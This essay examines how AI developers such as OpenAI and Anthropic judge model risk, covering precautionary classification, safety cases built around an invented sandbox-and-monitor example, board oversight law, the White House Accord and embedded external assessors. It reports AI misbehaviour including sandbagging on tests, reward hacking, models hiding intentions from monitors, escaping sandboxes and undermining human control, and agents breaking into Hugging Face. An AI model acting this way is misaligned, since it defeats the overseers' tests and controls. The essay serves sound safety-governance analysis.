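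OpenAI soon applied the rule to more of its products. It gave the same reason for treating its GPT-5 reasoning model as "High" in biology. In December 2025, the company was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk, according to a brief in *OpenAI* that mentioned stronger models for cyber defence (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that the company treated as "High" for cyberattack, again as a precaution. By May, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" in both fields, the first of its Instant models to be treated this way.

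*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as a practice other developers could copy. The rule is sensible because laboratory evidence takes time to arrive. If OpenAI had waited for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, it would have released several models before it had an answer, and the answer would still have been uncertain.

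A precautionary classification can also be wrong, and some of the harm then falls on users. The model may refuse a biologist's legitimate question, or a security researcher may lose access to a useful tool. At the "High" level, this is usually tolerable because the developer can still sell the model with stronger safeguards. A false alarm at the "Critical" level could do far more harm because it could halt development. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing.

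The rule still relies on judging by tests. A company has to prove a model safe only after test results have raised a doubt, and only for dangers with a threshold. Someone must also decide how much doubt is enough to require that proof, since testers can rarely rule out a danger completely.

A safety buffer would make that decision more consistent. Developers commonly commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests, but outsiders may still find better methods. The critique therefore recommends that OpenAI add to a model's score a conservative estimate of how much better elicitation would raise it. A buffer of ten points would have lifted Larch's first score of 52 above the indicative threshold, and the committee would have treated the model as dangerous without waiting for an engineer to improve its tools. The Preparedness Framework contains no such buffer. In 2026, OpenAI wrote in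 the Frontier Governance Framework that it uses "appropriate safety margins" but did not give their size, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same margin to each model.

### Dangers that have no reliable test

Before any of this testing begins, OpenAI has to choose which dangers to test for. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

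- The risk is plausible, which means that staff can identify how AI would lead to severe harm.
- It is measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe by the framework's definition.
- The risk is "net new", because people could not have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

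Three fields meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The committee can use the criteria to limit speculation in a principled way. A critic who fears some other disaster can try to show how it would happen and how to measure it.

Requiring a danger to be measurable is awkward, however, because a danger can be severe before anyone has invented a test for it. The newest dangers are the least likely to have good tests. If OpenAI left such a danger out, it would not measure the danger at each release, so no score could trigger stronger safeguards.

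Even a measurable danger can become clear too late. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in self-improvement by making a major advance in AI five times as fast as in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, the acceleration would have been under way for months. The company partly avoids the problem with an alternative test of whether the model works as a superhuman research scientist.

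OpenAI answers the wider objection with a second list, its research categories. These are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria, often because staff do not yet understand them well enough to measure them rigorously. The list includes acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI commits to studying how each could cause harm and to developing tests. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the company's practices.

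The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. This would undermine every other score in the Capabilities Report. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes it, or by assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can do. The company can therefore act on a danger that it cannot measure well, and may have to, according to the framework's footnote on harms that have never occurred.

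These categories only partly answer the objection. OpenAI describes its responses to them as "potential", and it promises to measure the tracked fields at every release, but not these categories. A danger could remain under research while models became steadily better at causing it. The same is true of harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria. The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and relies mostly on experience, expecting monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

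A broader measure might give some warning of dangers that nobody has a test for. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A large improvement in perplexity could prompt a committee to look for new dangers.

The measure has serious limits, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. Even with a reliable figure, a committee would know only that a model had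 become more capable in general, and would still have to work out what harm it could do.

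## The case for requiring proof of safety in advance

A committee that judges by tests normally lets a model proceed unless a result raises doubt. Supporters of proof in advance want to reverse this default for harms that are both severe and irreversible. The developer would have to justify going ahead, and would hold the model back if the evidence were inconclusive. OpenAI already applies a rule of this kind in one small area. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

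Nobody can prove mathematically that a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Requiring proof mainly changes what the company does when its committee cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable.

### Why waiting for evidence can mean waiting too long

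The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which nearly a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". If decision-makers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared, or make the harm impossible to prevent.

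Which mistake is worse depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks OpenAI starts from the position that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and he regards any difficulty in giving that guarantee as the laboratory's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could and did pay for the damage. He thinks the situation is very different if the damage has no limit, since no company could compensate people for a catastrophe.

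A company also influences how much evidence of harm exists. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. They argue that a high standard of evidence leads people to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that AI companies control much of the information researchers would need. They conclude that governments should first adopt rules that bring evidence to light. They wrote about public policy, but the same problem can arise inside a company. A team that wants an early release has little reason to look hard for danger if executives will delay a model only when they have proof of danger. Requiring proof of safety instead means that the team has to pay for the tests.

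Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports a related criticism from David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI. He thinks the company fixes problems only when they emerge, and that this makes failures certain. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation specialists, whose industries adopted their present precautions after disasters that killed thousands of people. Robinson expects an irreversible loss of control to do far more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, so an AI company that waited for a disaster before taking precautions might not get a second chance.

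When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) how such a loss of control could happen soon. AI systems could take over AI research entirely, which he thinks could take from several months to several years. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the algorithms again. If this feedback were strong enough, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

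At that speed, a two-week round of tests would cover at least eight months of progress at the earlier pace. A committee could receive an accurate report on a model that was already obsolete. Releasing models in stages and correcting mistakes would also become much harder, because staff would have little time to learn from one stage before the next.

The other half of Christiano's argument is about what the systems would try to do. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Christiano thinks this training could motivate agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical. If developers built superintelligent systems without much better alignment, he expects people would permanently lose control of them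 and most people could die.

He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That implies about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He describes the numbers as subjective beliefs and calls the existing evidence on the feedback "very uncertain". The acceleration could stop if computing power runs short, or if research problems become harder as the easier ones run out.

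Christiano's argument supports requiring proof of safety in advance, because a company could not correct this mistake after making it, though he does not propose a rule about who must prove what. A sceptic can reply that if a 4% estimate with no model behind it is enough to stop development, almost any fear could stop it. Supporters therefore need a way to examine particular claims about safety, so that a developer can answer a doubt with evidence and proceed.

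### How a safety case works

Advocates of requiring proof in advance usually propose a safety case, a structured argument that Google DeepMind requires before the general release of a dangerously capable model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a case for a model on an isolated computer would not cover the same model with internet access.

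The company that made Larch, the invented model from the first section, might write a small safety case before training a successor. The figures are again invented.

- **Claim:** The training run will not cause severe harm outside the company.
- **Argument:** The model can do such harm only by reaching the internet. The sandbox will keep it offline, and if it does get out, a monitor will alert staff in time to stop it.
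- **Evidence:** Earlier models spent three weeks trying to break out of the sandbox, and engineers fixed every gap they found. Staff then staged 200 break-outs, and the monitor caught 190. In drills, staff stopped the run within ten minutes of an alert.
- **Conditions that would void the case:** Someone finds a new flaw in the sandbox, staff miss an alert, or the new model proves much better at hacking than the models that tested the sandbox.

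The internal safety committee can challenge each part. A member might say that the first sentence of the argument is false because the model could hide a flaw in code that employees later use elsewhere. No sandbox test result would answer this objection, so the authors would have to narrow the claim or add an argument about code.

Another member might question how the two safeguards fit together. Suppose the staff estimate a 1 in 50 chance that the model escapes from the sandbox. The monitor missed 10 of the 200 staged break-outs, or 1 in 20. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen is

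1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000.

But a model that can find a gap everyone else missed may also be unusually good at hiding from the monitor. If it evaded the monitor half the time, the chance of both failures would be 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. The risk is ten times as high, even though the test results are the same. A list of scores would probably have hidden the assumption that the two failures are independent, whereas in a safety case the authors have to defend it.

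The conditions at the end limit the argument to the circumstances in which the committee accepted it. If an engineer found a new gap in the sandbox halfway through training, the company would have to stop and repair the case, even if the model had done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for real training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to complete structured safety documents, ideally amounting to a safety case, before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls such a safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

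The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and AI agents would check the training tasks for flaws that let a model earn a high score by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two further measures. Staff would track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if set limits are exceeded. They would also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looked good to a grader might learn to hide its intentions, leaving monitors with less evidence.

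For containment, OpenAI would use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model can access. This partly addresses the weakness in the Larch example, where older and possibly weaker models did the testing. Staff would also keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did. For monitoring, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

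The rules on approval depart further from OpenAI's earlier practice. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary of the proposal, someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond. A group of senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

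The new veto lets the head of safety stop a training run, a power the Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases. But executives who report to the chief executive may hesitate to use it. Mowshowitz would also give the veto to the board and technical staff, so that it is not confined to one level of management.

The senior leader in charge of the run would answer for the safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee could read the case, and auditors would have enough access to check it. If anyone found a new problem that might void the case, the company would start a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published them. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

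The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A model trained under a strong safety case could therefore still need a separate argument for use by employees or customers. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of present practice, but he would not count it as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about listing risks one by one, presumably because the list could omit the one that matters. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

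### The Nimrod safety case

The long record of safety cases in other industries shows that a company can complete one and still not know about the danger. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is safe. They may stop once the document looks complete, especially if they already believed the system was safe.

The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft on 2 September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped and probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The design had put fuel dangerously close to a heat source for decades.

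The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that this work had been the best opportunity to find the flaw. He found that those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to advise independently but endorsed the work without checking it properly.

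An AI company could easily repeat these mistakes. Its staff may have worked on a model for a year and used it every day without trouble before they write the safety case. They also face a release date, whereas the Nimrod was already in service when its safety case was written.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would begin by asking what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the equipment. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). To counter the bias towards supporting evidence, she proposed that analysts try to show that a system is unsafe, using hazard analysis techniques designed for this purpose.

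OpenAI's dissent report is a similar remedy, because it assigns someone to attack the argument. Whether it works will depend on how much time and access the dissenter has. Someone who received the Larch safety case the evening before the decision could question the assumption of independence but not run a new test of the monitor. The training team could also write a reply and carry on, unless one of the leaders with a veto found the objection convincing. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has also agreed with four outside assessors on work that will complement its safety cases.

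### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to what Haddon-Cave meant by a risk case. In the first, Anthropic set out to judge how much catastrophic risk its AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards in place. It focused on a few of the most prominent dangers. The report lists the company's models and describes its safeguards, including how it protects model weights from theft.

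Someone writing a Risk Report has to say how much risk there is, which is a more open question than the one in a safety case. They can report bad news and still complete the task, whereas someone writing a safety case would have failed. But a Risk Report does not by itself require the company to stop, and Anthropic's executives still make that decision. The first report was also more than 100 pages long, with one appendix redacted, whereas Haddon-Cave recommended a short document.

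Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for how external reviewers are chosen, when they work, what they can access and what their reviews contain. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, just as the ministry and BAE Systems chose their own adviser on the Nimrod, but the trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too close to the company.

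Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, in a rewrite that made its policy less strict in other ways. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz identifies flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and thinks the change broke promises on which many people had relied. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy bound it to pause under some conditions, whatever its competitors did. It also supports the Risk Reports and the move towards external review, and says that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

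This kind of flexible policy makes the burden of proof depend partly on competitors. That may be realistic, but it weakens the protection when companies are racing, which is when they are most likely to take risks.

### What caution costs

Delay is expensive and can slow safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The restrictions appear to have delayed some safety research, since OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved paused work to more secure systems. Users also wait longer for any benefits of a new model.

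A committee can compare these costs with the harm that a delay might prevent. In the following invented example, severe harm would cost 1,000 units and a month's delay costs 1 unit. The delay pays for itself if

reduction in the probability of harm × 1,000 > 1,

which means a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points. If a month's work on safeguards lowered the probability from 0.8% to 0.5%, the company would give up 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 3. If the work lowered it only to 0.75%, the expected saving would be half a unit, and the delay would not be worth its cost.

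The answer changes with the assumed costs:

| Cost of severe harm | Cost of a month's delay | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | More than 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | More than 1 |
| 100 | 1 | More than 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | More than 0.001 |

If 1,000 units stood for $500 billion, a loss OpenAI would class as severe harm, one unit would be $500 million. A company that lost $5 billion for each month of delay would be in the second row and would need ten times the reduction in risk to justify waiting.

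The third row could describe the same disaster from the viewpoint of a company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage. The company bears much of the cost of delay, while strangers would bear most of the harm, so its executives can make a decision that is sensible for shareholders but bad for everyone else. The last row is closer to the catastrophe Christiano has in mind, though its figure may still be too low for the deaths of most people.

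In the Larch example, whether to wait also depends on who is right about the monitor. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a month's work would only break even at the original costs, even if it removed the risk completely. If the risk is 1 in 100, a month's work that halved it would save 5 units. The committee would therefore gain more from testing whether a model that escapes can also evade the monitor than from arguing about caution in general.

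The calculation also doesn't justify waiting indefinitely. The first month of delay might reduce the risk by 0.3 percentage points, the second by 0.15 and the third by 0.05. In that case, the company should go ahead after two months, provided that the remaining risk is acceptable. A delay helps only if staff use it to improve the safeguards or learn more about the model.

No test can measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened, so the committee would still depend on estimates. The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing what an opponent of delay has to believe. At the original costs, someone who refuses a month's delay must think that the work would prevent severe harm in at most one case in a thousand. Christiano estimates the risk for the coming year at 4%. If he is right, a month's delay would need to remove only a fortieth of that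 risk to be justified.

But his estimate concerns the danger from AI development in general, and one company's delay might barely change that danger. The delay could even increase it if a less careful competitor took the lead. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had to decide on its own pause without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that would require every company to show that its safeguards were adequate before any of its models passed one. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor what the model does, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

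Common rules would greatly reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting and make the simple calculation a better guide for each company. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the rules and what part governments might play.

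## The case for independent checks on the company's judgement

Whether a company relies on tests or requires a safety case, someone has to decide if the evidence is good enough, and at an AI developer that person usually gains from going ahead. Executives and employees often own shares, a launch brings in revenue, and the people who built a model want it used. Supporters of independent checks therefore think that who judges the evidence matters more than which method the company uses.

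The case for independent checks applies even if everyone at the company is honest. Staff who assess a model make many small choices, such as which attackers to consider and which odd results to dismiss as errors. Suppose they face five such choices, and each time the more convenient of two defensible answers halves the estimated risk. Without writing anything plainly false, someone who always chose the convenient answer would report 1/32 of the risk reported by a colleague who always chose the other. A safety case would not remove this bias if the same people wrote and approved it.

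Test thresholds fixed in advance leave a company less room to reach convenient answers, but the company also chooses the thresholds and can change them. OpenAI accepts part of the case for outsiders. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using them.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Few boards had more formal freedom to do this, because OpenAI's was the board of a non-profit that controlled the business and had no duty to make money for investors. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

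Altman returned four days later, after what Stokel-Walker describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. Most of the directors behind the dismissal then left the board.

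The directors had the legal power they needed, but an AI company depends heavily on a few hundred skilled people and an enormous amount of computing power. If the staff and the main supplier side with the chief executive, the directors may keep legal control of a company that can no longer do its work.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The review found in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Two of the former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, publicly defended their decision that May. *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* (D'Cruze, 2024) reported Toner's claims that the former board learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it was public, and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. The new directors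 replied that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming".

No release was at stake in the episode, so it is not a case of directors trying and failing to stop a dangerous model. But trust still bears on safety when directors learn about models mainly from executives, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot rely on his account of a test result. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, if accurate, concerned the sort of decision an overseer needs to hear about beforehand.

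The directors also gave employees very little evidence for their accusation, so staff had to choose between an unexplained charge and a leader most of them supported. Findings from someone outside the dispute might have made the board's case easier to defend. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since gained the power to halt a single release. That power may be easier to use because it does not require dismissing the chief executive.

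### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors, but it is narrow. Under the business judgement rule, a court will not normally second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, even if the results were terrible.

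The duty is usually named after the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of making illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In approving a settlement, the judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing important information to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the principle in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information they get from it.

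For years, shareholders almost never got past the first stage of these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report serious problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but nothing in the board's minutes showed that the directors had heard about them. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and said that general reports on the business could not replace a system for overseeing food safety.

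A court applied the same reasoning in the Boeing case of 2021. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers mentioned the subject to directors only when they chose to. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the board treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the claim against the directors proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither ruling established what the directors had done, because at that stage the courts had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true.

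Safety is very likely to count as mission critical at a company that builds frontier models. Its board would be wise to make one group of directors responsible for safety, discuss it on a fixed schedule, record the discussion in its minutes, and require managers to report serious problems without being asked. Directors would be most at risk if they learned that a model had escaped from its test environment and did nothing.

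Bad judgement alone rarely breaches the duty, because shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed the main oversight claims against directors of Citigroup, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of the coming mortgage crisis. The court distinguished failing to oversee fraud or other illegal conduct from failing to foresee how much a business risk would cost. In the Larch example, the board committee read a summary, asked two good questions and let the release stand, so its members would almost certainly not be liable if Larch later caused a disaster. A claim over an emerging risk is even harder to win, because the directors may have had no warning to ignore.

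The duty is also usually enforced only after a disaster, when shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses. People harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of claim. But laws on AI safety could strengthen the duty. If a company is legally required to follow its published framework, directors who knowingly let executives ignore it are tolerating illegal conduct, which is much closer to *Caremark* than to *Citigroup*.

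### Three lines of risk control

Delaware's courts require a system for informing the board but leave directors to design it. Many banks and other large companies use the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. The first line is the staff whose work creates the risk. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams, who also run most of the safeguards. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, security and compliance, who support and challenge the first line but still answer to executives. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, which should have the power to appoint and dismiss the head of internal audit.

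Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the earlier study of risk assessment at AGI companies, proposed in 2023 that AI developers adopt this model. He expected it to expose dangers that each team assumes another is handling. In a separate article on internal audit, he added that the auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee could then take a concern about managers to the directors without going through those managers.

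An internal auditor at the company that made Larch could check whether staff had set the pass mark of 60 before seeing any results, whether the chief executive had heard about the specialists' disagreement, and whether anyone had closed the gaps behind the red team's three successes. The auditor would not need to know how dangerous Larch is, so people who are not AI researchers could do the job.

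Internal audit is limited because a company could follow a poor procedure perfectly and still pass. Schuett calls internal audit an obvious first step but accepts that it may not be sufficient.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories, and CNA (2026) reported the dates they set.

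| Layer in the Accord | Nearest place in the three lines model | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, and prevent hacking or unintended access to systems | First line | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems | Second line | Form by 31 December 2026 |
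| Independent external auditor | Outside the company | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Above all three lines | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has no equivalent of internal audit. Its internal team both checks and repairs the controls, so it would later be checking its own repairs. The external auditor may partly make up for this, but an outside firm may not see as much of the company's daily work as a permanent team would.

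Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls, so the first auditors may begin without an agreed measure of what is adequate. None of the four layers, as Crowell & Moring summarise them, includes a power to stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees for safety, so the Accord could make more difference at companies such as Meta and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks gave no director specific responsibility for overseeing these decisions.

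Signatories face no legal penalty for breaking the Accord, which says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to slow development.

### What state laws and the EU code require

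California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out and the extent to which they use outside assessors, but they do not have to use any. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also requires an anonymous channel for staff to report dangers, with regular updates to directors.

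New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach and gives companies 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm also reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 to create a validation process for AI auditors. This could become important because requiring an independent audit means little if anyone can claim to be a qualified auditor. In Congress, a proposed FRONTIER Act would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation nationwide.

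The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the three lines model, with separate roles for managing risks, monitoring them and giving directors assurance. It calls for support from internal audit or outside assurance where appropriate. Companies must give the people in these roles enough money, staff and information to do the job, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities. Under the Code, independent outsiders should also evaluate a model unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

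Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that do sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

State authorities can also act without waiting for a shareholder or an auditor. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no voluntary assessor would see.

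### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a model may already have done harm inside the company. The model's safety also depends partly on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

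Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo and three other organisations: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that develops ways to understand models' behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work.

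| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
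| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. From early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' step-by-step reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

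OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because directors will receive evidence that executives have not selected or summarised.

Apollo's terms similarly give it some freedom and OpenAI some control. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. But it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo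 Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

These terms do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

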